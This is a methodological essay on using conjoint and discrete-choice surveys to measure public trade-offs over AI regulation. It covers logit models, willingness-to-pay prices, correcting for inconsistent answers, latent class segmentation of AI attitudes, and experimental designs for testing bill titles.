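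V = 0.60 × independent testing + 0.30 × public disclosure + 0.45 × barred release + 0.10 × (benefit / $100)

Each of the first three terms counts if the package contains the rule and is zero if the row is marked "none". Developer testing, disclosure to a regulator and staged release would each have a separate coefficient.

If the ε terms are independent of each other and all follow a particular distribution, known as the type I extreme value distribution, the chance that a respondent picks package A over package B has a simple form:

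P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B))

This is the conditional logit, which the economist Daniel McFadden set out in 1974. To estimate it, a computer searches for the coefficients that make the respondents' actual answers most probable.

If independent testing has a coefficient of 0.60, adding it to one of two equally attractive packages raises that package's chance of being chosen from 50% to 65%, a gain of 15 percentage points rather than 60. If the package already had a 90% chance, the same rule raises it only to 94%, since few people are left to persuade.

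The willingness to trade is the loss of income that exactly cancels the appeal of a rule. For independent testing:

0.60 − 0.10 × (m / $100) = 0, so m = (0.60 / 0.10) × $100 = $600

By the same calculation, public disclosure is worth $300 a year and barred release $450, each compared with having no such rule.

We can check the first figure by comparing two packages that differ only in testing and benefit. The first has independent testing and a $200 benefit, so its V is 0.60 + 0.20 = 0.80. The second has no testing and a $1,000 benefit, so its V is 1.00. People pick the first package in 1 / (1 + e^0.20), or 45%, of choices. The share is below half because choosing it means giving up $800 for testing that is worth $600 to them. If its benefit were $400, the two packages would tie.

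Dividing one coefficient by another also cancels out differences in how consistently people answer. All the coefficients shrink as the unseen part of utility grows, so people who answer haphazardly have smaller coefficients in every row. If the testing coefficient were 0.60 among graduates and 0.30 among everyone else, the second group might care half as much about testing, or it might answer less consistently. If its money coefficient were also half as large, both groups would value testing at $600.

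Estimating these prices requires assumptions that the AMCE doesn't need. The formula for V adds up the values of the individual rules, so it treats independent testing as worth the same with or without public disclosure. The two may overlap, and researchers who suspect this should include a term for the combination.

The conditional logit also implies that the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same when a third is added. Bogiatzis-Gibbons says this assumption is often absurd in politics, since the arrival of the Reform party would presumably change the odds of choosing Labour over the Conservatives. The assumption matters little in a survey that shows two packages per screen. It would matter more if researchers used the results to predict choices with "no new law" as a third option, which would probably take more support from the laxer package than from the stricter one.

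The model above gives everyone the same coefficients, so a price of $600 could mean that nearly everyone would pay about that much, or that half would pay nothing. A mixed logit lets the coefficients vary from person to person. The next section covers how to look for groups that an average can hide.

### How far to trust a price

A price inherits the uncertainty of both coefficients. Suppose the standard errors are 0.04 for independent testing and 0.005 for each $100 of benefit, which is roughly what 2,000 respondents would give. If the two errors are unrelated, the standard error of the price is approximately

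$600 × √((0.04 / 0.60)² + (0.005 / 0.10)²) = $50

The 95% confidence interval then runs from about $500 to $700. Statisticians call this approximation the delta method.

The delta method works badly in small surveys. With 125 respondents, the number that satisfied the market researchers' rule of thumb in the previous section, both standard errors would be four times as large, and the delta method would give an interval from about $210 to $990. But the uncertainty is lopsided, because underestimating the money coefficient raises the estimated price more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it. Fieller's method, which accounts for this, gives about $270 to $1,150. Many researchers get a similar result by simulation. They draw thousands of plausible pairs of coefficients, divide each pair, and keep the middle 95% of the answers.

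If the money coefficient is so imprecise that it might be zero, Fieller's method gives no finite interval. This is the right result, because researchers can't use a survey to put a price on anything else unless it shows that people care about the money on offer.

An estimate with a narrow interval can still depend on extrapolation. Adding up the three prices suggests that a package with all three rules is worth $1,350 a year more than one with none of them, but benefits in the table differ by at most $800. Even at that gap, with the strict package paying $200 and the other $1,000, the model predicts that 63% would choose the strict one. The survey therefore never reaches the point at which half of the respondents switch, and the $1,350 figure assumes that dollars beyond the range count exactly as much as dollars within it.

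An extra dollar may not always add the same amount to V, even within the range. Suppose researchers estimate the money levels separately and find that moving from $200 to $600 adds 0.55 to V, while moving from $600 to $1,000 adds only 0.25. The straight-line average is still 0.10 per $100. But people receiving $1,000 would give up about $655 to gain independent testing, while people receiving $200 would want about $480 to accept losing it. Reporting $600 for both groups would hide this $175 difference, which is larger than most of the sampling error.

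### Prices in children instead of pounds

Trade-offs can also be measured in units other than money. Bogiatzis-Gibbons plans to measure how much accuracy Britons would give up for safeguards on the social-care software described earlier. Respondents learn that, of every 100 referred children, social workers without the software make correct decisions about 80, wrongly close the cases of 10 who are at risk, and wrongly investigate 10 who are safe. Each program on offer would prevent between 0 and 10 of each kind of mistake.

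The other three attributes are safeguards. The first is how open and understandable the program is overall, and the second is whether parents and social workers can follow its reasoning about a particular child. The third is whether the program only recommends a decision or makes a preliminary one that the social worker has to override.

The registry entry *Public Attitudes Towards AI in Children's Social Care* explains that researchers can divide a safeguard's coefficient by that of either accuracy measure. Suppose, for illustration, that full openness had a coefficient of 0.40 compared with secrecy, and each at-risk child per 100 referrals whose case the program kept open had a coefficient of 0.10. Respondents would then accept a program that missed four more at-risk children per 100 referrals in exchange for full openness.

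Dividing one accuracy coefficient by the other gives an exchange rate between the two mistakes. Bogiatzis-Gibbons compares this with criminal justice, where earlier studies found that people would rather acquit the guilty than convict the innocent, though that preference has been shifting. In child protection the preference might well be reversed, because a missed case leaves a child in danger.

He plans to fit several models and report them all. The simplest is a logit with the same coefficients for everyone. The others are mixed logits, including one that allows preferences to be correlated, because a person who cares about one kind of accuracy may also care about the other. Another version forces everyone's accuracy coefficients to be positive, on the reasonable assumption that nobody wants more mistakes. This rules out dividing by zero or a negative number when computing trade-offs, but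 some respondents' coefficients can still be so close to zero that their estimated trade-offs are implausibly large. As a further check, he will estimate the trade-offs directly instead of computing them from two coefficients.

The AMCE is an average over whatever preferences people have, and the invented survey with its 60% and 40% produced a valid one. He therefore goes too far when he argues for these models by writing that the AMCE effectively assumes people have the same preferences over the other attributes. His better argument is that an average doesn't show how much people disagree. The mixed logit can estimate this, but its estimate depends on the assumed shape of the disagreement, usually a bell curve, so he intends to check whether other shapes change the results.

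Surveys about AI rules could adapt this design to replace a money row that people don't believe. Respondents could choose between policies that trade independent testing against months of delay before a new model becomes available. Delay is easier to picture than a change in average household income, and opponents of strict testing often raise it. But a trade-off measured in months is hard to compare with anything else a government might do.

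### When people change their answers

All these calculations treat each answer as the respondent's true preference. Clayton and colleagues tested this by repeating eight published conjoint studies on subjects such as immigration, climate agreements and housing. They assigned two to each of 3,289 Americans. After five tasks from a study, respondents saw the first task again with the left and right profiles swapped.

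When respondents saw the same task again moments later, they chose the same profile only 77% of the time on average, even though they had passed an attention check. The figure ranged from 73.0% to 80.7% across the eight studies, while choosing at random would give 50%. None of the 9,472 respondents across all the team's surveys reported noticing that a task had been repeated.

Trade-offs seem to be part of the reason. In another survey, which the team repeated after about a week, people gave the same answers to three ordinary questions about party and policy 87% to 97% of the time. In a candidate conjoint that used the same policy positions, they did so 79.5% of the time.

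To correct for this, Clayton and colleagues assume that each respondent truly prefers one profile but reports the other with probability τ. Two answers to the same task agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the reliability R is

R = (1 − τ)² + τ², which gives τ = (1 − √(2R − 1)) / 2

A reliability of 77% implies that τ is about 0.13. Roughly one answer in eight is the opposite of what the respondent prefers.

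Such errors don't cancel out. If most people prefer packages with independent testing, more answers switch away from it than towards it, which pulls every marginal mean towards 50% and every AMCE towards zero. Reversing the pull takes one line each:

corrected MM = (MM − τ) / (1 − 2τ)

corrected AMCE = AMCE / (1 − 2τ)

In the count example, the correction raises the marginal mean of independent testing from 58% to 61% and lowers that of no testing from 44% to 42%, so the AMCE grows from 14 points to 19. The corrected AMCE would be 21 points with the lowest reliability from the eight studies and 18 with the highest. The correction also explains a figure in Bogiatzis-Gibbons's plan. At a reliability of about 80%, a true effect has to be 3.9 points to appear as 3 points, the smallest effect his survey can detect.

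The correction makes the estimate larger but no more certain, because the standard error grows in the same proportion as the effect, from 0.8 to 1.1 points here. Uncertainty about τ increases it slightly further. An effect that was indistinguishable from zero before the correction will normally stay that way.

Unreliable answers change estimated prices much less than they change AMCEs. Dividing the AMCE of testing by that of money gives the price people put on testing, and errors shrink both AMCEs by the same factor, which cancels out. The cancellation is only approximate with a conditional logit, but the survey can still give a decent estimate of what people would trade, as long as errors are equally common in all tasks.

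Comparisons between groups are more easily distorted. Suppose the true AMCE of independent testing is 20 points in two groups, but reliability is 85% in one and 70% in the other. The measured effects would be about 17 and 13 points, and a researcher might report a disagreement that doesn't exist. Clayton and colleagues often found lower reliability among younger, male and non-white respondents, so they advise estimating it separately for each group.

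In their replications, correcting for error widened about 82% of the differences between groups, narrowed about 12% and reversed about 5%. For instance, Republicans had appeared more opposed than Democrats to admitting migrants who work as house cleaners, but after the correction Democrats appeared more opposed. In another study, a 4-point gap between men's and women's views of immigrants who had previously entered without authorisation nearly disappeared.

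A new survey needs only one extra task, a repeated one, to measure reliability. For an old survey without a repeated task, researchers can look at how often people pick the same side in pairs of tasks that differ in seven attributes, six, five and so on, and extend the line to zero differences. This estimate came close to the directly measured reliability in all eight studies, but it is still an extrapolation, and the team prefers new data where researchers can collect them.

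The correction depends on the assumption that errors are unrelated to what people prefer. One test is whether some pairs of profiles produce more errors than others. Clayton and colleagues measured the reliability of 48 pairings of news articles in two separate samples. If certain pairings were harder, their reliability should have been low in both samples, but the correlation between the samples was only 0.23 and could have been due to chance. The same correlation for types of respondents was 0.85.

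In the random utility model, ε may be part of the preference rather than an error. Someone who is torn between two packages, and would pick the first 87% of the time, gives matching answers in 77% of repeated tasks. So does someone who firmly prefers the first but chooses the other package by mistake 13% of the time. The torn person's answers need no correction, and the original estimate of 14 points may better predict how people like her would vote.

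If indecision were the main cause, people should be more consistent when the profiles differ more. Clayton and colleagues found no systematic sign of this in realistic designs, which favours their reading. But two packages that differ in every row can still be hard to choose between, so the evidence isn't decisive. It seems wise to report both the corrected and the uncorrected figures.

Bogiatzis-Gibbons plans a further check that surveys on AI rules could copy. He will let the coefficients differ between people who repeat their first choice and people who change it. If those who change it put less weight on every attribute, careless answers are a plausible explanation. If they care less about accuracy but just as much about openness, a single correction for all respondents would be wrong.

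## Finding groups with different preferences

The $600 price of independent testing in the previous section is an average, and it may not describe anybody. The 2,000 respondents could all hold roughly that view, or they could belong to two very different groups:

| | Share of respondents | Coefficient of independent testing | Coefficient of each $100 of benefit | Price of independent testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
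| **Class 1** | 60% | 1.0 | 0.05 | $2,000 |
| **Class 2** | 40% | 0 | 0.175 | $0 |
| **Average** | | 0.60 | 0.10 | $600 |

People in Class 1 would give up $2,000 a year for independent testing, while people in Class 2 would give up nothing. The $2,000 figure is far outside the survey's $800 range, and people in Class 1 still choose independent testing 65% of the time when it costs $800 more.

The $600 figure still has a use. If voters had to choose between independent testing at a cost of $600 and no testing at no cost, about 67% of Class 1 and 26% of Class 2 would choose testing, or 50% overall. So $600 is the price at which the public splits evenly, but it would be wrong to conclude that most voters are nearly indifferent at that price. (Averaging the two prices instead of the coefficients gives $1,200, so researchers should say which average they report.)

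Overall shares don't reveal the two classes. The table below shows how often respondents would choose a package with independent testing over one with no testing, first with the two classes and then if everyone had the average coefficients:

| Income given up for independent testing | Two classes | Everyone alike |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 64% | 65% |
| **$400** | 55% | 55% |
| **$800** | 47% | 45% |

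Researchers can detect the classes because each person's answers resemble one another. With two classes, 27% of respondents who faced the $800 choice twice would choose independent testing both times, compared with 20% if everyone had the same preferences.

### How a latent class model works

A latent class is a group of respondents with similar preferences, which researchers infer from the answers because they can't observe it. A latent class choice model gives each class its own coefficients in the conditional logit from the previous section. Since nobody knows which class a respondent belongs to, the model averages over the possibilities. If π_c is the share of respondents in class c, and P_c(answer) is the logit's probability that a member of that class gives a particular answer, the probability of all six of a person's answers is

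P(answers of i) = Σ_c π_c × P_c(answer 1) × P_c(answer 2) × … × P_c(answer 6)

The formula multiplies the probabilities of a person's answers inside the sum over classes because each person stays in the same class throughout the survey. The log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of the resulting probabilities over all respondents, and the best estimates are those that maximize it.

Finding them would be easy if researchers knew who was in which class, and sorting people would be easy if they knew the coefficients. The usual method, the expectation-maximisation or EM algorithm, alternates between the two problems:

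1. Start with random coefficients and class shares.
2. Work out how likely each respondent is to belong to each class, given her answers: h_ic = π_c × P_c(all answers of i) / Σ_k π_k × P_k(all answers of i)
3. Refit the logit for each class, counting each respondent's answers in proportion to h_ic, and set each class's share to the average of h_ic.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the log-likelihood stops rising.

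To see step 2 at work, take a respondent who chooses a package with independent testing and a $200 benefit over one with no testing and a $1,000 benefit. A member of Class 1 does this 65% of the time and a member of Class 2 does it 20% of the time. Before the answer, the chance that she belongs to Class 1 was 60%. Now it is

0.60 × 0.65 / (0.60 × 0.65 + 0.40 × 0.20) = 83%

If she makes the same choice three times, the chance rises to 98%.

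The log-likelihood never falls from one round to the next, but the algorithm can stop at a solution that is better only than nearby ones, so researchers run it from many starting points. In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, a study of American attitudes to AI, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) used 500 random starts and ran the 50 best to completion.

### Why few tasks blur the classes

Sorting people into classes is harder than the 98% figure suggests. Only about one respondent in six would choose independent testing all three times. The others would give mixed answers or mostly prefer the money, and many of them could belong to either class. If researchers assigned each person to the more likely class, they would sort 79% of people correctly after three such tasks and 89% after six.

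Most tasks in a randomised survey also reveal less about which class a respondent belongs to. When both packages pay the same, choosing independent testing raises the chance that a respondent is in Class 1 only from 60% to 69%. In the example design, the sharp contrast between testing at $200 and no testing at $1,000 appears in 2 of every 81 tasks, so only about 14% of respondents would see it at least once. Researchers can give everyone two or three such tasks, provided they exclude them when calculating the AMCEs, which depend on randomly assigned levels.

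Assigning each respondent to a class and treating the assignment as fact leads to errors. After three sharp tasks, 47% of respondents would be assigned to Class 1, although its true share is 60%. Suppose 80% of Class 1 and 40% of Class 2 would vote for a testing bill. Among the people assigned to each class, the figures would be about 77% and 53%, so the gap would shrink from 40 points to 24. The estimated shares π_c don't have this problem, because the model doesn't assign anyone to a single class.

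Rafe and colleagues estimated that they sorted about 89% of respondents into the correct class. When they compared the classes on other questions, they used the estimated error rates to correct for sorting errors, which make differences between classes look smaller. This correction is named after Bolck, Croon and Hagenaars.

### How many classes to use

Adding a class always improves the fit, so researchers need a penalty for complexity. The most common is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

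BIC = −2 × log-likelihood + p × ln(n)

Here p is the number of estimated quantities and n the sample size, and a lower value is better. In the example survey, each new class adds eight coefficients and one share. With 2,000 respondents, adding a class lowers the value only if the log-likelihood rises by more than 34. If n is the number of choices (12,000) instead of the number of respondents, the threshold is 42. Researchers use both definitions of n, which sometimes lead to different numbers of classes.

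Another common measure is entropy, which runs from 0 to 1 and shows how clearly people fall into classes. With two classes, entropy would be 0.34 if every respondent had an 83% chance of belonging to one of them, and 0.87 if that chance were 98%. Many researchers want at least 0.8. But entropy only describes how confident the sorting is, so it can be high even when the number of classes is wrong.

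A more demanding test is to fit the model to five of each person's six tasks and check how well it predicts the sixth. If three classes predict no better than two, the third probably describes noise. Researchers should also split the sample randomly in half and fit the model to each half separately. If a class makes up 25% of one half but has no counterpart in the other, they shouldn't present it as a main finding.

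Careless respondents can form a class that passes all of these tests. If 10% of people click at random, the model may produce a class with coefficients near zero in every row, and the same class will appear in both halves. Researchers might then wrongly conclude that a tenth of the public is indifferent to AI rules. Some researchers add a class with all coefficients fixed at zero to absorb random answers, but people who don't care about the rules will end up there too. A repeated task can't distinguish the two groups, since both would repeat their choice about half the time. Attention checks and very short completion times are more useful. A coefficient for position can account for respondents who always click on the left-hand package.

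AI agents that always choose independent testing could form the opposite kind of false class, with a very large coefficient for testing and coefficients near zero for everything else. This class would look like a group of respondents who care strongly about safety.

Differences in how consistently people answer can also split people with the same preferences into two classes, because haphazard answers shrink every coefficient. Researchers should therefore compare the classes' willingness to pay as well as their coefficients. Two classes with the same willingness to pay probably differ only in how consistently they answer.

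### Alternatives to classes

The mixed logit usually assumes that coefficients follow a bell curve, which suits preferences that vary by degree but would misrepresent the two-class example. A bell curve with the same average and spread as the two testing coefficients would peak at 0.60, a value that nobody in the example has. It would also put 11% of people below zero, implying that they dislike independent testing, when nobody in the example does.

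Hierarchical Bayes, which is popular in market research, usually estimates the same kind of model but also produces coefficients for every respondent. Six answers provide little information about one person, so the method pulls each estimate towards the population average. This reduces error, but it also makes people look more alike than they are. Researchers who search those estimates for clusters may therefore miss real groups.

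Max Goplerud, Kosuke Imai and Nicole Pashley developed a method for conjoint experiments. Like a latent class model, it mixes several logits, but it uses respondents' characteristics, such as age or chatbot use, to help predict their group, which partly makes up for the small number of tasks. It also shrinks small differences between levels to zero, so if a group doesn't distinguish between a staged release and no limit, the two levels merge. This helps when a table has many rows and levels, because an ordinary latent class model would estimate a separate coefficient for each level in each class, and many of them would be noise. Researchers still have to choose the number of groups.

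For a survey on AI rules, it makes sense to fit both a latent class model and a mixed logit, and compare how well they predict answers that were not used to fit either model. The Goplerud method is better if the main question is who belongs to each group.

### The groups in existing AI surveys

The studies in the table below divide the public into groups by their views on AI, using questions about attitudes or beliefs rather than choices between policy packages. Most use latent class analysis, which has the same mixture formula as the choice model, but each class has its own probability of giving each answer to each question instead of its own coefficients.

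Rafe and colleagues used nine questions from an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey. Six measured concern about specific risks, such as job losses or impersonation. The others covered excitement, trust, and whether regulation goes far enough. An earlier study, *Whose AI?* (Bao and colleagues, 2022), grouped Americans by the risks and benefits they saw in AI.

Two reports by the research organisation Diffusion sorted people into "mindsets" by their attitudes to AI, including how concerned or excited they were. *California AI Compass* used a survey from spring 2025, and *UK Compass* used one from late 2025. Both reports also advise campaigners and politicians on how to talk about AI.

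Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and three colleagues surveyed people about whether AI would complement workers or replace them, and how it would affect prices and product quality. The study appeared in *Public Opinion Quarterly*, according to Dolan (2026), *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*. The abstract of an earlier version, the preprint *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, says only that "a significant portion" of the public sees AI as a threat. The names of the four groups come from Magistro (2026), *Mapping the Mindsets*.

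| Study | Sample | Method | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafe and colleagues | 5,255 Americans | Latent class analysis | Concerned Pragmatists (42.8%), Extreme Alarm (29.1%), Moderate Skeptics (17.5%), AI Ambivalent (10.6%) |
| *Whose AI?* | 2,700 Americans | Latent class analysis | Negative (33.3%), ambivalent (28.5%), tepid (24.0%), ambiguous (7.5%), indifferent (6.6%) |
| *UK Compass* | 2,774 British adults, after weighting | Latent class analysis | Disengaged Traditionalists (24.1%), Alarmed Populists (19.5%), Market Optimists (16.3%), Pragmatic Sceptics (16.3%), Hopeful Regulators (12.8%), Uncertain Middle (11.1%) |
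| *California AI Compass* | 1,400 Californians | Factor analysis, then k-means clustering | Cautiously Disengaged (30%), Hopeful Regulators (23%), Alarmed Populists (19%), Market Optimists (14%), Pragmatic Skeptics (14%) |
| *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* | 6,056 Americans and Canadians | Latent class analysis | Complementers, Substituters, Skeptics, Uncertains |

Researchers have used latent class analysis on related questions. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Will AI Take My Job?*, studied fear of losing work to AI and robots among more than 48,000 people in 16 Latin American countries. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compared 1,100 local politicians in Canada with 5,510 of their constituents and found systematic differences in how they expect AI to affect firms, consumers and workers. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic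 to Concrete*, used a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries to look for people campaigners could mobilise, and identified "Tech-Positive Urbanites" and "World Guardians".

The group sizes in the table are hard to compare across studies. The two groups that Diffusion considers optimistic make up 29% of the British public, while the least worried class in the Pew data makes up 11% of Americans. The countries may differ, but the studies also used different questions, numbers of groups and group names. The class that Rafe and colleagues call "AI Ambivalent" has the most trust in AI, and 44% of its members are more excited than concerned, so another team might have called them optimists.

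### What attitude groups can't show

A person who says she is extremely concerned about six risks hasn't said which one she would give something up to reduce. Among people in the Pew data who are already worried, the level of concern also only weakly predicts views on regulation. About 67% of the Extreme Alarm class think regulation hasn't gone far enough, compared with 65% of the Concerned Pragmatists. These two classes make up 72% of the public, but for someone drafting a bill they are nearly the same.

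The Californian mindsets differ more, with support for strong laws over trusting companies ranging from 48% among Market Optimists to 82% among Alarmed Populists. In every mindset, more people favour strong laws than oppose them, though respondents didn't have to give anything up for them.

*UK Compass* comes closer to measuring trade-offs. It asked people to choose between paired statements. In one pair, 78% preferred letting the government investigate, audit and halt risky systems, while 10% preferred trusting leading AI companies to manage safety voluntarily. However, Diffusion formed the mindsets from people's attitudes to AI, then compared the policy choices of each group. The pairs also had fixed wording, so researchers can't tell how much each government power contributed to the result.

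Diffusion says that its mindsets predict policy views better than any single demographic characteristic does. That is probably true but unsurprising, because the questions about mindset overlap with the questions about policy, and a question about age does not. People who say AI is developing too fast and that they distrust the companies behind it will tend to want stricter rules.

Grouping people by their beliefs can still explain why they want a policy. Magistro reports that Substituters, who expect AI to replace workers, are more likely to support automation taxes, immigration restrictions and heavy regulation of AI. Dolan adds that people who see AI as a threat favour measures that delay job losses, while more optimistic people prefer retraining. A choice model might put a Substituter and a parent worried about chatbots in the same class because both would accept trade-offs to get strict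 testing. Knowing that their reasons differ would be useful to a campaigner, but isn't necessary for forecasting the vote.

Researchers could connect the two kinds of groups by asking the same people both kinds of questions. The AI-and-jobs team may already have the data. In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues analysed a conjoint experiment with 6,000 respondents. Magistro says that article and the study of belief types came from the same November 2023 survey. If Substituters and Complementers made similar trade-offs in the experiment, the belief groups would be a poor guide to what people would give up.

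Group differences matter most when groups react in opposite directions. In California, adding "before China does" to a question about whether America should advance AI raised net importance (the share calling it important minus the share calling it unimportant) from 20 to 35 points. It rose by 41 points among Alarmed Populists but fell by 33 among Market Optimists. If half of each mindset group saw each version, the fall is based on roughly 100 people per version and has a margin of error of more than 20 points. The two groups probably did react differently, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

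### Groups or slices of a continuum

Three of the four classes that Rafe and colleagues identify correspond to neighbouring points on the answer scale. The typical answer to all six risk questions is "somewhat concerned" among the Moderate Skeptics, "very concerned" among the Concerned Pragmatists and "extremely concerned" in the Extreme Alarm class. Cutting a continuum into pieces would be expected to produce this pattern, which gives reason to doubt their conclusion that Americans form qualitatively distinct groups and do not lie on a single continuum of concern.

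The BIC was still falling at seven classes, the largest number the team tried, so it doesn't identify four as the best number either. The team chose four because the improvements became smaller and a fifth class would have contained only 1.5% of the sample. Preferences that vary continuously often produce this pattern, since each additional class describes them a little better.

Latent class analysis also assumes that answers are unrelated within a class. This was false for 26 of the 36 pairs of questions. The team attributes the failures to similar questions sharing an answer scale. But only 18 pairs are within the same set, either the six concern questions or the three others, so at least eight failures link questions from different sets. People within a class apparently still differ in how worried they are overall.

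The best evidence against a single continuum of concern comes from a question about driving. Moderate Skeptics rated AI drivers lowest compared with human drivers, even though the Extreme Alarm class was far more worried about AI. The paper attributes this to trust, but 79% of the Extreme Alarm class distrust AI with important decisions, compared with 46% of the Moderate Skeptics. People seem to differ in more than their level of concern. The British mindsets also suggest this. Just over 80% of both Pragmatic Sceptics and Disengaged Traditionalists are concerned, but 82% of Pragmatic Sceptics have used AI tools, compared with 31% of Disengaged Traditionalists. However, two continuous scales, one for concern and one for familiarity, could produce these results without any distinct groups.

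The four-class pattern looked similar among Republicans and Democrats, and it remained when the team dropped any one of the nine questions, but this doesn't establish that people fall into distinct types. Dividing people into short, medium and tall would also produce the same groups in every sample, though height varies continuously. The resemblance between the British and Californian mindsets is even weaker evidence, because Diffusion kept the Californian structure for Britain and split one group in two. In California it used k-means, which always returns as many clusters as the researcher requests.

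The same problem arises with choice data. Suppose every respondent in the example answered the $800 question three times. With two classes, 16.5% would choose independent testing every time. If people's chances of choosing it instead varied smoothly and symmetrically, with the same average and spread, the figure would be 16.9%. Telling these apart with 80% power would take almost 60,000 respondents. With only two answers per person, no sample size would be enough, because both cases would produce the same pattern of answers. Varied tasks provide more information, but in a typical survey with six of them, it is still much easier to show that people differ than to show that they form groups.

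Researchers can fit one model that assumes distinct classes of respondents and another that lets preferences vary continuously, then compare how well each predicts the answers of people left out of both. If neither predicts clearly better, they should report quantities that don't depend on which model is used, such as the share of respondents who would accept an $800 cost for independent testing. If both models estimate that share at about 47%, a legislator can use the figure without knowing whether the classes exist.

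## Designing a test of policy labels

Suppose a legislature is considering one of the packages from the example table and could call the bill either the AI Safety Act or the AI Innovation Act. The rules are the same under either title. The title could make people more or less favourable to the bill as a whole. It could also change how much weight they give to each rule.

A label can change average support for policy packages without changing how much weight people give each feature, and vice versa. If "Safety" raises support by 6 points for every package, strict or lax, the weights stay the same. If it makes people care more about independent testing and less about money, strict packages gain support and lax ones lose it, so average support may not change.

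### Where to put the title

The simplest design adds a row for the title, which a computer draws separately for each package, like every other attribute. Suppose people choose the Safety Act 53% of the time when it meets an Innovation Act. Both packages have the same title in half of the tasks, so the marginal means are 51.5% for the Safety Act and 48.5% for the Innovation Act, and the AMCE of the title is 3 points. With 24,000 packages, the survey could detect an AMCE as small as about 1.8 points. Researchers can also estimate the AMCE of independent testing separately for each title, which shows whether the title changes the weight people give to testing.

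One problem with this design is that respondents see both titles within a minute or two, and some will notice that an Innovation Act bars releases as often as a Safety Act does. Others may read the title and skip the rest. *Examining labelling effects within discrete choice experiments* (2013), which used a survey about walking trails on Irish farmland, found evidence that some respondents chose on the label alone. Adding a title row may also change the effects of the other attributes, since Fu and Li expect an attribute's effect to depend on how many others are shown with it. A survey with a title row could therefore give different results for the testing attribute than an older survey without one, even if nobody cared about titles.

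Alternatively, researchers can assign each respondent one title and put it on every package she sees. A thousand people compare versions of the Safety Act, and another thousand compare versions of the Innovation Act. This design resembles a debate over amendments to a bill that already has a name.

However, a forced choice can't show whether the title affects support in this design. The Safety Act group sees 12,000 packages and has to choose exactly 6,000 of them, so the share is 50% whether people love the title or hate it. The random utility model gives the same result. If α is the appeal of the title, the two packages on a screen have the utilities

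U_A = α + V_A + ε_A

U_B = α + V_B + ε_B

A respondent picks package A if U_A − U_B is positive. α is the same for both packages and cancels, so the title can influence her choice only by changing V, that is, by changing how much weight she gives the rows.

To detect a change in support, researchers need a question whose average answer can change. They can ask respondents to rate each package, or ask whether they would prefer it to current law. They should ask the second question about both packages, not just the one the respondent chose, because the title may have influenced that choice. Researchers can also give the two packages different titles, but this only shows which title people like better, and both packages could still be less popular than no new law.

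A third design compares labelled packages with unlabelled ones, headed "Package A" and "Package B". Without an unlabelled group, a 6-point lead for the Safety Act could mean that "Safety" attracts people or that "Innovation" puts them off. Here too, only ratings or a comparison with current law can show a change in support. Splitting 2,000 people into three groups instead of two makes the smallest detectable differences about a fifth larger.

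*Labeled versus Unlabeled Discrete Choice Experiments in Health Economics* used this design to study bowel cancer screening in the Netherlands. One version of the questionnaire named the tests, such as colonoscopy, and the other called them "screening test A" and "screening test B". The names appeared to significantly influence people's choices, and they reduced people's attention to the attributes. But 46% of those who received the labelled version replied, compared with 39% for the unlabelled one, so different kinds of people may have answered each version. A survey on AI rules can avoid this problem by showing the policy titles only after people have agreed to take part.

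For most purposes, it seems best to assign each respondent the Safety title, the Innovation title or no title, and to collect both choices and ratings. One or two tasks with competing titles can come at the end, when seeing the other title can no longer affect the main answers. Researchers who want to generalize about safety titles should also use several of them, since people may dislike the sound of a particular one.

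### When a title implies content

People may support a bill called the AI Safety Act because they assume from its title that it requires strict tests. A politician choosing a title may not care why it works, but a researcher who wants to know whether the wording itself sways people has to separate its effect from the effect of that assumption, which is the problem of information equivalence again.

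One way to do this is to vary at random whether people see the rules. In this invented example, four groups say whether they support one bill:

| | AI Safety Act | AI Innovation Act | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Title only** | 70% | 56% | 14 points |
| **Title and rules** | 66% | 62% | 4 points |

The Safety title adds 14 points when people know nothing else about the bill and 4 points when they can read the rules. Political scientists call the 4 points a controlled direct effect, because the rules are the same for everyone. The 10-point difference is the eliminated effect, the part that disappears when people can read the rules.

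Maya Sen's survey about US Supreme Court nominees had this structure. Of her 1,650 respondents, 886 saw each nominee's party and 764 did not. Among Democrats, black nominees' advantage over white nominees was smaller when the profile included the party, probably because respondents who did not see the party treated race partly as a clue to it.

The eliminated effect can arise even if people infer nothing about a bill's content from its title. Perhaps they assume that every AI bill is weak, and a reassuring title helps a weak bill more than a strict one. Stating strict rules would then shrink the title's effect. Researchers can test for implied content by asking people in the title-only groups what they think the bill contains. If both groups expect the same rules, implied content can't explain the 10 points.

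The remaining 4 points may not come from the title's wording either, because people may still make different assumptions about things the table leaves out, such as which party sponsored the bill. If some people also don't believe the rules they read, the eliminated effect will usually understate how much the title implied.

In a conjoint survey, the groups that see the rules can rate many packages. Researchers can check whether the title's 4-point average effect combines, say, a 9-point gain for lax packages with a 1-point loss for strict ones. If so, the title changes both support for the bill and how much weight respondents give the rules.

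This comparison needs a large sample because it subtracts one difference from another. With 500 people in each of the four groups, each rating one bill, the test has 80% power to detect an eliminated effect of about 12.5 points. Detecting the 10-point effect in the example with the same power would take about 3,100 people in total.

### When one title makes answers less consistent

A title can also change how carefully people answer. Someone who thinks she knows what a Safety Act contains may skim the table, and haphazard answers shrink every coefficient in her group. A conditional logit estimates only the product of a row's true weight and the group's consistency, or scale, so researchers should compare prices, from which scale cancels out. Suppose the three groups produce these results:

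| | Coefficient of independent testing | Coefficient of each $100 of benefit | Price of independent testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No title** | 0.60 | 0.10 | $600 |
| **AI Safety Act** | 0.45 | 0.075 | $600 |
| **AI Innovation Act** | 0.45 | 0.10 | $450 |

The coefficient on independent testing is a quarter lower with either title than with no title. Among people who saw the Safety Act title, the coefficient on money is also a quarter lower, so they would give up as much money for testing as people who saw no title, and only the consistency of their choices seems to have changed. People who saw the Innovation Act title would give up $150 less for testing than people who saw no title.

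Because a computer assigned the titles at random, a lower AMCE under one title is an effect of that title on people's choices. But, like a smaller coefficient, it doesn't show whether people care less about testing or pay less attention. Repeating a task in each group helps distinguish the two.

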